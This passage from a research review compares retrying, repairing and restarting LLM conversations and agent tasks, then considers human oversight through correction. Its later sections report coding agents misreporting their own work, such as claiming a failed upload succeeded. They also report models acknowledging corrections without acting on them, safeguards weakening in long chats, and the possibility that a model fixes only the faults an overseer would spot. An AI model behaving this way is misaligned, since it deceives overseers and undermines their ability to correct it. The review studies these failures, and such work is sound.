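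Yang attributes these shortfalls to tasks that differ in difficulty, which is surely right, but the same explanation could apply to Verdent. If we calculate $p_1$ for USEagent in the way that Yang did for Verdent, it comes out at 6.7%, a fifth of the agent's first-attempt success rate. The method thus finds severe contamination in attempts that had no context in common. (USEagent also ran at temperature zero, which probably made its retries more alike.)

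The USEagent study has more direct evidence that a failed attempt can mislead an agent. In one group of 100 tasks, the agent started with a patch from an earlier failed attempt. It often kept modifying that patch even when the patch was in the wrong place, and it completed 8% of the tasks. These were hard tasks that other agents had already failed, and the researchers didn't run them without the patch, so we can't tell how much of the failure the patch caused.

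The experiments in which researchers replaced a model's old replies are better evidence that a transcript can do harm. Yang's figures can't show how much of that harm a clean restart would undo for a coding agent. To measure that, researchers would have to retry each task an agent had failed, once from a clean restart and once by continuing the old conversation. Comparing the retries with $p_0$ isn't enough, because the tasks left over after a first attempt are harder than average.

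### Is it better to repair a program or write a new one?

Programming is the clearest case in which a failed attempt can raise the chance of success, because running the program produces an error message. The useful comparison is between a repair and a new program that cost the same. Among problems on which the first program failed, let $r$ be the chance that a repair works and $s$ the chance that a new program works, with costs $c_r$ and $c_s$. For the next attempt, repair is the better buy when

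$$\frac{r}{c_r} > \frac{s}{c_s}$$

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama. After a program failed its tests, the model read the task, the program and the error message, explained what was wrong, and wrote a new version. The researchers compared the results with the same number of programs written from scratch.

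The gains from repair were small and depended on how the researchers divided the attempts. On APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 did best when it wrote many programs and repaired each one once. Ten programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs, while two programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh ones. A program that starts from the wrong idea may be hard to fix by editing, and writing more first drafts raises the chance that one is nearly right.

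Repair is also hard to predict because $r$ and $s$ tend to rise together. A stronger model fixes more of its failures but is also more likely to succeed if it starts over.

The main obstacle to repair was GPT-4's explanation of the error. Olausson and colleagues had 16 programmers explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. With GPT-4's explanations, 33.3% of the repairs passed the tests, compared with 52.6% with the programmers' explanations. On the hardest problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers. Some of the programmers' explanations expressed uncertainty, but none of GPT-4's did. A weaker model's repairs also improved when a stronger model explained the errors.

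#### Repair with newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) found that repair now works for more models. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 wrote short Python functions and could revise each one up to four times after reading the error. All seven improved on both sets of problems, by 5 to 30 points, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. For four models, Arimbur also compared repair with five fresh samples. The figures below are for HumanEval, a set of 164 fairly easy problems.

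| Model | Solved with up to four repairs | Solved by at least one of five fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Repair solved more problems than fresh attempts for two of the models, the same number for one and fewer for the smallest, but where the results differed, the gap was only four to six problems. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the repairs used temperature 0 and the fresh samples 0.8. And the error messages came from the same tests that decided the score, so they could reveal the expected output to a model making repairs but not to one starting fresh.

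Arimbur concludes that repair always uses fewer tokens than resampling, but this seems to depend on when each method stops. Repair stopped as soon as a program passed, while the token count for resampling appears to cover five samples for every problem, including those solved on the first try. For Llama 3.3 70B, five samples took 231,000 tokens, or about 46,000 per round. The model solves about 83% of the problems on the first try, so stopping at the first success would bring the total below about 80,000, compared with 112,000 for repair. This estimate is rough because harder problems may need longer programs. By the same calculation, resampling would also use fewer tokens than repair for the other three models.

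How often the models fixed a program depended on the kind of error. On HumanEval, they eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. A wrong result often doesn't reveal its cause, whereas an undefined name points to the faulty line.

Repair is therefore most likely to work when the error message is specific, the program is close to right, and the model is strong enough to use the message. If the second repair has also failed, or the approach looks wrong, writing a new program is probably better than trying another repair. At each round, Arimbur's models read only the original task, the latest program and its error, rather than a long history of failures. This is closer to a restart that carries over a draft than to an ordinary chat.

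### Do later attempts benefit from earlier ones without new information?

Outside programming there is often no error message, and a later attempt can build only on earlier ones. Some results suggest that this is enough. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on three difficult reasoning benchmarks. They spent the same number of tokens on independent attempts as on attempts that refined previous ones. Refinement beat a vote over independent attempts in 95.6% of the configurations. This is the strongest evidence that a fresh attempt is not always better.

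Sinha and colleagues also found that working in sequence was better on their running-total task. They had Gemma 3 models answer each turn several times without written reasoning and took a vote, using as many tokens as the models would have spent on reasoning. Voting helped only slightly, while reasoning helped a lot. A vote can't replace the intermediate steps of a calculation if none of the attempts includes them.

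However, Yang, Li and colleagues found that current reasoning models gained little from criticizing and revising a finished answer. They could test two of their five models this way, and the table shows the percentage of problems each solved.

| Task and model | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts, model picks | One attempt, then a critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.7 | 80.0 |
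| Math, Qwen3-Next-80B | 51.7 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Programming, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99.0 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Programming, Qwen3-Next-80B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |

With two attempts, the researchers used the programming examples to choose which program to keep. In math, they kept the first answer if the two disagreed, so that column is weak evidence about voting. With only 60 math problems and 100 programming problems, most of the differences are too small to rely on. But revision never clearly beat fresh attempts, even with a generous token limit.

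These studies may disagree because they use "sequential" to mean different things. Extra reasoning before the first answer lets a model do work that it would otherwise skip. Refining an old answer also gives the model more time, but it starts from a wrong answer, and reasoning models have already checked much of their work before they reply. Even within one reply, reasoning past a certain length did worse than separate attempts with the same number of tokens in two earlier studies that Yang, Li and colleagues cite.

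Fresh attempts are also harder to make when a model acts on the world. If an agent has sent an email or deleted a file, a new conversation won't undo it. On 160 tasks involving everyday apps, Yang, Li and colleagues therefore had the models draft several plans and carry out only one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 82 tasks when it drafted two plans and 78 without this step, but three of the other four models did worse with it, often because they failed to produce a usable plan or choice. Having Flash review its progress every two steps instead reduced its total from 78 to 55.

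## What should be kept when a conversation is restarted?

By the tenth message, the analyst's conversation might contain the layout of the tables, a definition of "active", two wrong queries, a correct one and a database error message. A new conversation starts with none of this, so the analyst has to decide what to carry over.

The user's messages are usually safe to keep, since they state the requirements. The model's replies are harder to sort, because they may contain both the mistake that made a restart necessary and drafts or results that appear nowhere else.

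### How much of the conversation does the model need?

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations between people and chatbots such as ChatGPT, each with 5 to 10 exchanges. GPT-5.2 and three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) wrote new replies to each user message from the second onward. They replied once with the full history in context and once with each of four reduced versions. GPT-5 then compared the replies in pairs for quality and for staying on topic.

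The table shows for how many of the four models each reduced version did about as well as the full history.

| What the model reads besides the current message | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| All the user's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the last message and reply | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| All the user's messages, without the replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
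| Nothing | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

"About as well" is a generous standard because it includes clear losses, as long as the margins of error around the two win rates were no more than 10 percentage points apart. Still, one-sentence summaries often beat the full history with about an eighth of the context.

They also made the new replies about 25% shorter and kept them closer to the question. In one conversation, a user who had already received a long program for splitting text asked for a different test function. The model rewrote the old program and never produced the new function when that program was in context, but it wrote the function when a one-sentence summary replaced the program.

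Part of this advantage may come from the limit on reply length. Qwen3-4B could write only 1,024 tokens per reply, including its reasoning, so anything that shortened its replies also made them less likely to be cut off.

People often change the subject in real conversations, so less of the history needs to be kept. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback, such as "Use Python instead of Java", which a model can often follow with only the user's earlier messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back without such detail, as in "The second one is wrong", and many of these make no sense without the model's earlier reply.

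It's hard to predict automatically which messages need the model's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues trained a small classifier to decide when to hide those replies from GPT-5.2. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance but still used 87% of the tokens.

### How old replies leak into new ones

One user asked GPT-5.2 for a function to plot data with UMAP, a method that draws complex data as a flat map with similar items close together. The model set the function to compare items by Jaccard distance, which suits yes-or-no data. Later the user wrote "Use TSNE instead", meaning t-SNE, a similar method. GPT-5.2 kept the Jaccard setting in the new function. Without its earlier replies in the context, it used the standard settings.

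The researchers count this as a bug and say that the setting doesn't work with t-SNE in scikit-learn, the library the function used. But scikit-learn's t-SNE does accept Jaccard distance, so the example shows that old settings persist, not necessarily that they do harm. Qwen3-4B made a clearer error. It listed *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* as novels with child narrators, and when the user then asked for an abstract of a text that mentioned neither book, it listed both again.

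The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for harmful carry-over in GPT-5.2's replies to 150 of the conversations. It found some in 104 of 729 replies (14.3%) and in 59 of the conversations (39.3%). In the most common type, GPT-5.2 followed an assumption from an earlier reply instead of the user's latest instruction.

The researchers then replaced the old replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of the same length, and the carry-over disappeared in every case. They take this as evidence that content matters more than length. But the result was almost guaranteed, since a model can hardly repeat an old mistake when the text containing it is gone.

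### Writing a consolidated restart

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) presents AC3, a system that rebuilds a conversation around what the user has asked for. Its instructions for writing the new request also work for a person doing this by hand:

1. Collect all the user's messages and leave out the model's replies.
2. Combine them into one request, keeping exact numbers, names, formulas, formats and examples.
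3. Where the user changed a requirement, keep only the latest version.
4. If the user wants several separate outputs, number them.
5. Don't add any assumptions that the user didn't state.

The analyst's new request might read: "Count the customers who placed at least one order in March. Leave out accounts with code 7, which are test accounts. The layout of both tables is below." It doesn't mention whether accounts are open or closed, because the model introduced that distinction.

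The user then adds anything useful that exists only in the model's replies or in tool results, such as the current draft of a program. Copying this material is the riskiest step because it can bring the old mistake back. A draft that passes its tests is safer to copy than the model's explanation of what the user wants.

### What if the confused model writes the summary?

Laban and Hayashi advise having the model consolidate the requirements. This saves the user work, but the model writes the summary with its own mistakes still in context. If it has taken "active" to mean "open", it may list that definition as one of the analyst's requirements.

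The AC3 experiments suggest that this risk is serious. GPT-5-mini received tasks in pieces, and a second copy of it, the analyzer, wrote out the full request and reviewed the earlier replies against it. When the analyzer wrote the request from the user's messages alone, accuracy was 80% on math, 53% on code and 32% on database queries. When it could also see the model's replies while writing the request, accuracy fell to 40%, 11% and 8%. Without any analysis, accuracy was 60%, 16% and 4%, so analysis based on the whole conversation was worse than none on math and code.

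These were single runs on about 20 problems per task, chosen because GPT-5-mini often failed them. The researchers also tried telling the analyzer to separate what the user had said from what the model had assumed, but this didn't close the gap in a test on even fewer problems.

A larger test used all 107 database problems, not just the hard ones. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the queries, and in two conditions a model summarized the whole conversation as faithfully as it could.

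| What the model reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary, with one extra model call per turn | 53.3% |
| A faithful summary, with two extra model calls per turn | 47.7% |
| The user's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| The conversation without the model's replies | 69.2% |
| AC3's restart, with a request written from the user's messages alone | 75.7% |
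| The original request in a single message | 94.4% |

The summaries did no better than the full conversation, and the researchers found no identified errors in the 340 they checked. This isn't surprising, since the summarizer was instructed to preserve content rather than look for errors, but a user who asks for "a summary of our conversation so far" gives much the same instruction. The two experiments show that carrying errors over can do damage, but neither measured how often a particular error survived in a summary.

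One-sentence summaries may have worked well in real conversations because they were short and the user's messages stayed in the context word for word. A short summary can omit incorrect details, as the neutral summary in Shnaidman's experiment omitted the false claim. The safest way to get a model's help with a restart is probably to paste only the user's messages into a new conversation and ask the model to combine them into one request.

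### Systems that restart automatically

ERGO, which Khalid and colleagues introduced in 2025, restarts a conversation when the model's uncertainty rises sharply. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. If token $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The 73% to 27% split in the earlier temperature example has an entropy of 0.84 bits, while a 99% to 1% split has only 0.08. When entropy rises sharply, ERGO has a model rewrite the user's messages as a single prompt, without the old replies. This trigger can miss a misreading if the model is confident in it, because entropy may never rise.

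AC3 checks whether the model's work conflicts with the user's request. Its analyzer compiles the request from the user's messages, then reads the whole conversation and lists what the model got right and wrong. If it finds a conflict, AC3 replaces the conversation with the compiled request, the work it judged correct and the user's latest message. The default version skips the first one or two user messages and restarts at most three times.

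The table compares the two methods' percentage scores on the hard problems for GPT-5-mini. Both methods started from the same troubled conversations and changed only what the model read before its final reply. ERGO's score on Actions is a range because the records don't show exactly which problems counted.

| Method | Math | Code | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
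| ERGO | 80.0 | 43.9 | 12.0 | 43.5–52.2 |
| AC3, default version | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |
| The conversation without the model's replies | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |

AC3 scored higher than ERGO on three tasks, but with so few problems the ranking is uncertain. The researchers tested the difference on math and code, where it could easily be due to chance. Deleting the model's replies beat both systems on three of the four tasks. AC3's gain in math may have little to do with the restart. In tests with three other models, 47% of the analyzer's outputs on math already contained the answer, and there was no gain when they didn't.

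AC3's trigger was also less selective than its design suggests. On these tasks, the analyzer found a problem in 94% to 99% of the turns it checked, so AC3 restarted almost every time.

AC3 also wasn't selective about what it kept. The researchers removed passages from the model's old replies one at a time and found that, on average, each removal barely changed accuracy. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that most single replies have no effect on the final score. AC3 discarded all 7 harmful passages it could be scored on, but it also discarded every passage that had helped, and it kept only 5 of 66 overall. The researchers conclude that the gain comes from restating the user's request.

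### When the user's messages aren't enough

These tasks suit restarts unusually well because the user's messages contain everything the model needs. The researchers also tried AC3 on tau2-bench, where an agent handles a customer's phone problem by running checks on the account and the device. Their results appear only on the agent's side of the conversation.

| What the agent reads | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
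|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| AC3, default version | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| The conversation without the agent's side | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without its earlier results, the agent kept running the same checks until it reached the limit on steps. AC3 avoided this by recording what the checks had shown, but it still scored 7 to 12 points lower than the full conversation, a difference that could be due to chance with only 19 tasks. There may have been little to gain, since one researcher who read 11 failures by GPT-5-mini blamed only one on context contamination.

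Ordinary chats fall somewhere in between, and the evidence depends on which model judges the replies. GPT-5-mini preferred AC3's replies to those written with the full conversation 83.8% of the time. In a smaller check, it also preferred replies written after an AC3 restart to those written from the user's messages alone, but three other models judging the same replies had the opposite preference. Huang and colleagues also relied on one model as judge, although one of the researchers checked 80 of its quality judgments and agreed with 74.

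### Repairing one misreading

Sometimes a single misunderstanding causes the trouble in a conversation that is nearly all right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a system that estimates which of the model's earlier inferences was wrong. Loci keeps an inference, checks it with the user or removes it, depending on how likely it is to be wrong.

Suppose a customer asks a booking assistant for a nonstop flight, "not before 6 p.m." The assistant records "nonstop" correctly but misreads the time as "before 6 p.m." It offers flight A, which leaves at 3 p.m., and the customer turns it down, but the assistant can't tell from the rejection alone what is wrong.

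Loci considers each remaining flight and asks which recorded requirements would have to be wrong if the customer wanted that flight. Let $\rho$ be the assumed chance that a recorded requirement is right. A flight gets a factor of $\rho$ for each requirement it meets and $(1-\rho)q$ for each one it breaks, where $q$ reflects how plausible that particular mistake is. With $\rho = 0.9$ and $q = 1$, the weights are:

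| Flight | Departure | Stops | Recorded requirements it breaks | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 p.m. | 0 | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 32% |
| C | 8 p.m. | 0 | Time | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 32% |
| D | 2 p.m. | 1 | Nonstop | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 32% |
| E | 9 p.m. | 1 | Both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 4% |

If $b(x)$ is flight $x$'s share of the total, the probability that requirement $i$ is wrong is the combined share of the flights that break it:

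$$c_i = \sum_{x \text{ breaks } i} b(x)$$

This gives 68% for the time and 36% for "nonstop". The two add up to more than 100% because both could be wrong.

Loci then applies two thresholds. Suppose it keeps any requirement with less than a 40% chance of being wrong and removes any with at least a 90% chance. The chance for the time requirement falls between them, so the assistant asks whether the flight has to leave before 6 p.m. The customer says no, so the assistant drops that requirement and can offer B or C without asking about stops again.

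The main experiment used games of 20 questions. Llama 3.1 8B tried to guess an animal, food, object or place, and sometimes drew a wrong inference from an answer. After a wrong guess, Loci took an average of 8.1 more interactions to reach the right answer. This was 46% to 79% fewer than the best rival method in each category, which checked the model's most recent inferences first. Restarting took 41.8 interactions on average, about five times as many as Loci.

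That comparison is unfair to a consolidated restart. The restarted games kept only the fact that the last guess was wrong, so the model had to ask everything again and could make new mistakes. A person restarting a chat would copy over the answers they had already given.

Restarting did much better when the model had less to ask again. In a test based on requests such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city, restarting took 3.2 interactions, compared with 2.6 for Loci and 3.3 to 3.5 for the other repair methods. Removing suspect requirements without checking them worked better still, because the model could recover any lost information with a simple question.

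Llama was not good at finding its own misreadings. When it ranked its earlier inferences by how likely they were to need repair, recovery took longer, and using Loci's ranking instead shortened it by 41%. But Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, which is realistic for flight bookings but much less so for an essay. It also assumes the user hasn't changed their mind and answers the checking questions correctly.

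### Work the model has already done

Restarting has more drawbacks when an agent has already done things that a new conversation can't undo. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions by how easily they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing, and creating one is easy to reverse. Cancelling a booked ticket may incur a fee, and a sent email can only be followed by a correction. A settled payment may be impossible to take back.

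In one study, agents performed simulated tasks such as planning an event or arranging travel. Partway through, the user changed the request, for example from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue, so that it conflicted with something the agent had already done. One method undid everything and started again. The other, selective revision, went back only to the first conflicting action that the agent couldn't simply undo, and kept everything before it.

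| Method | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Actions wasted per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Selective revision | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |

Full restarts wasted between 9.7 and 15.5 actions, depending on the kind of change, while selective revision wasted about one. The difference in quality between the two methods could be due to chance. But full restarts used fewer tokens, so they were wasteful mainly in the actions they discarded. Discarding actions matters more when they are bookings or emails than when they are file reads.

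The timing of the changes probably helped selective revision. In the one run that Zhai and colleagues trace step by step, the conflicting action was the last of nine before the user changed the request, so the agent could keep the other eight. A user who noticed a problem later would lose more work. Someone correcting a model's mistake, rather than changing the request, may also not know which action to go back to.

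If a user restarts a conversation with an agent, the new request should list what the agent has already done. Otherwise the agent may repeat an action, such as booking a second ticket.

### Branching, clearing, compaction and memory

Users can avoid some of this loss by saving the conversation at a good point before trying something risky. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari, 2025) describes a prototype for this, modeled on version-control software. Suppose a programmer has spent twelve messages speeding up a Python program and wonders whether to rewrite part of it in another language, Rust. They can explore Rust in a separate branch that starts with those twelve messages, then return to the original conversation and bring back only the messages they want.

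In 30 programming scenarios with deliberate detours, branching shortened the context from 31 messages to 13. Response quality rose by only 2.5%, though it rose more when the detour was far from the original topic. Branching, like editing an earlier message, helps only if the misunderstanding came after the split.

According to Huang and colleagues, coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor manage their context automatically, with methods that include discarding old tool results and summarizing early messages when the context fills up. Users can also clear a conversation or compact it into a summary by hand. Clearing removes the history, so the user has to supply the request again. Compacting is more convenient in a long session, but the summary may preserve a misunderstanding.

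Automatic compaction may also come too late. In its test with 107 database problems, the AC3 paper tried MT-OSC, a method that condenses the history at regular intervals. At its standard setting, MT-OSC changed only 6 of the conversations, because most ended before it had anything to condense. When it was set to act earlier, accuracy was 47.7%, compared with 56.1% for the full conversation.

With memory that carries over between chats, the analyst doesn't have to describe the same tables every week. But if the assistant has saved "active means open" as a preference, the misreading will return in the new conversation, and the analyst will also have to delete it from memory.

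## What follows for human oversight that relies on correcting a model in conversation?

A person who corrects a model may want a better answer and also be responsible for what the model does. A lawyer might review a model's draft in a chat and ask for changes before sending it to a client. A programmer might watch an agent work and redirect it when it starts editing the wrong file. Models can also do some of the checking, either by having one model critique and revise its own output before a person sees it, or by having two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, who picks one.

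In each case, somebody points out a mistake and then has to decide whether the model has dealt with it. The model's reply is often the easiest evidence to get, but it can be misleading.

### What the law and developers expect

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026, overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

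These requirements don't apply yet. The AI Act Documents edition of *Article 14* gives start dates of December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The article doesn't mention correcting a system by talking to it. A person can override an output or press a stop button even if the model doesn't follow a correction, so a chat box alone would probably not be enough.

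Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, says Claude should not undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down AI systems". Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it should not try to prevent a correction by lying, sabotaging work or escaping. The document is mainly concerned with Anthropic's own oversight, though it says that correction by users and by businesses that build on Claude often matters too.

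These rules concern a model's willingness to accept correction. But a willing model can still fail to change, because earlier text in the conversation can influence its answers even after the model has agreed to ignore that text.

### When the model agrees but does not change

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Clarification Is Not Correction*. In their opening example, a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

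The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash ambiguous writing, planning and coding requests that were later clarified. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the clarification in 93.5% of cases and revised their work in 86.4%, so at least 7% of the time they acknowledged the clarification without acting on it. On writing tasks, they revised their work more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the clarification (84.0%). Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the responses, so these figures may be less precise than they look.

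An apology is also weak evidence that a model has changed its position. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models reply when users challenge their claims. The models kept the original claim in 58.7% of replies that contained an apology and 68.1% of those that didn't. A model should keep its claim when the user is wrong, so these percentages aren't failure rates.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected because the agent had gone against what they asked for or meant. In 22.6% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by saying an upload had succeeded when it had failed. That share grew over time, although the overall rate of such episodes fell. An overseer who reads only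 the agent's report will miss these failures.

The same doubt applies when a model critiques its own output. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a conversation about chakras that shifted a model's internal representation of what is factual. The researchers then added an exchange in which the model reviewed its replies and said those replies had reinforced misleading ideas. This reversed only part of the shift. It's unclear how much the remaining shift would affect later answers, since the researchers measured it in the model's internal representations.

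### When the model changes because someone pressed it

Most of the evidence that models change their answers under pressure comes from tests with trivia, arithmetic and moral questions, where models varied widely in how easily they gave way. Any estimate of how often this happens to a lawyer or programmer supervising real work is inferred from those tests.

Many corrections concern things that the overseer is entitled to decide. If an analyst wants "active customers" to mean people who placed an order, the model should comply. Deference causes trouble when a correction gets a fact wrong, because the overseer may take the model's agreement as confirmation even though the model hasn't judged the matter independently.

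Developers' logs can't easily fill this gap, because they record that a developer objected and the agent changed course, but often not whether the developer was right.

### When the model changes in this conversation only

A correction normally doesn't carry over to a new conversation unless something stores it. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026), researchers criticized 6,377 answers from four models, and every time the model acknowledged the harm and accepted the criticism. When the researchers sent the original prompts again in new conversations, on the same day and a week later, the models still answered at least 99% of them.

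This is expected if services carry nothing over between chats, an assumption on which the paper's argument partly rests. The paper also counted agreement as a successful repair, so the 100% success rate doesn't show that the models would have refused a similar request later in the same conversation.

Tang and colleagues found that problems also recur in practice. When an agent went wrong in one session, the next session in the same project also had a problem 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. This doesn't prove that agents forgot their corrections, because some projects are harder than others.

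### Redirecting an agent during a task

An agent's mistake can persist outside the conversation as well as inside it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was using a map website to compare walking and driving times to a university. After the agent entered a starting point, the user asked it to start the trip at Randyland, an attraction in Pittsburgh, instead. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the form, so the agent compared times for the wrong trip, and starting a new conversation wouldn't have cleared the form.

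The study used 165 web tasks. The user interrupted the agent, usually 60% of the way through its original run, to add a missing requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a requirement. For added requirements, the table shows how many tasks the agents completed with and without the user's message. The last column counts tasks that an agent completed without the message but failed with it.

| Model | Completed without the update | Completed with it | Completed only without it |
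|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 91 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19 | 49 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 14 | 36 | 5 |

Redirection therefore did far more good than harm, but even the best agent failed 45% of the tasks. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Several small corrections can work less well than one complete correction. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks when the user interrupted once but 42% when the user interrupted three times, although the finished requests should have been equivalent. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well both ways. The baseline agent never received the missing information, so the study doesn't show whether restarting with the full request would have worked better than redirecting the agent.

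Developers often redirect agents. Tang and colleagues cite a study of real coding sessions in which users interrupted agents in 5% of interactions and pushed back on 41% of turns. In one example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a user asked an agent to update a README, a file that describes a project. The agent began running installation commands instead, so the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

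Where Tang and colleagues could see how an episode was resolved, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.5% of cases and corrected itself in only 3%. These figures don't establish that safety depends almost entirely on an attentive human, because the researchers counted a problem only if a developer had objected to it, which left out most of the mistakes that agents caught by themselves. They could also see a resolution in just 9.3% of episodes.

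Software can do some of the redirecting. *Wink* (2026) describes a second agent that watches coding agents in a system used by thousands of developers. In one case, a coding agent was reviewing code by hand even though the user had told it to use a particular tool, and the second agent steered it back. In a live trial, the second agent reduced tool failures, token use and the number of times engineers stepped in. Fewer interventions could mean that less went wrong, but an overseer would also want to know whether engineers were missing more problems.

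### Safeguards in long conversations

Long conversations can weaken behavior that a developer has already corrected in training. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) reports that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention their intent, but after many messages eventually give an answer that violates its safeguards. It gives no figures for how often this happened.

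OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model that fall with help from more than 170 mental health experts, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company put the new model's reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports further tests. In long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases involving suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. OpenAI did not give the rates before and after, so we can't tell how often the safeguards still fail. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

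Restarting puts the model back in the short exchanges where its safeguards work best, but it also removes warning signs. A request that looks harmless in a new chat may look very different alongside what the same person wrote an hour earlier. OpenAI therefore introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only in serious cases. With these and other changes, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and 52% in cases of harm to others.

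### What an overseer loses by restarting

A restart removes the correction along with the mistake, and it can also remove an agent's record of what has already failed.

The overseer may also lose evidence if each user deletes the chat and tries again, because nobody will notice when a failure repeats. One wrong query looks like an accident, but the same wrong query in six conversations suggests a fault in the system. Tang and colleagues could study thousands of failures only because developers had saved and published their sessions.

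A service can clear the model's context without losing the record by starting a new conversation and keeping the old one in a log that people can read but the model can't.

### Resampling until someone approves

Restarting creates a different problem when the overseer keeps asking for new answers until one looks right. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are right. The overseer accepts every right answer but misses one wrong answer in five. Of every 100 answers, the overseer approves 20 that are right and 16 of the 80 that are wrong. The share of approved answers that are wrong is

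$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 44\%$$

If an overseer catches 80% of errors, almost half of the answers they approve are therefore wrong. As with flawed software tests, more independent attempts don't change this share, but they increase the number of approved errors because fewer tasks end in rejection. The table shows the expected results for 100 tasks.

| Policy | Right answer approved | Wrong answer approved | Nothing approved |
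|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| Up to three attempts | 41 | 33 | 26 |
| Repeat until approval | 56 | 44 | 0 |

The result gets worse if the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the tasks and never solves the other 80. Its average accuracy is still 20%, but repeating until the overseer approves now ends with 80 wrong answers, because the overseer eventually misses an error on each hard task. A long run of rejections is therefore a reason to stop and get help.

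These examples assume that the overseer misses errors at random, but real overseers have blind spots. An overseer who never checks dates will reject answers with other mistakes, then accept the first answer whose only mistake is a wrong date.

Correcting the model in conversation doesn't avoid the problem, since the overseer still stops when the answer looks right. It could even make the problem worse, because the model can learn from each objection what this overseer notices and may fix only the faults the overseer would see. That is an inference from the selection argument, though, and a good correction can also make the model more accurate.

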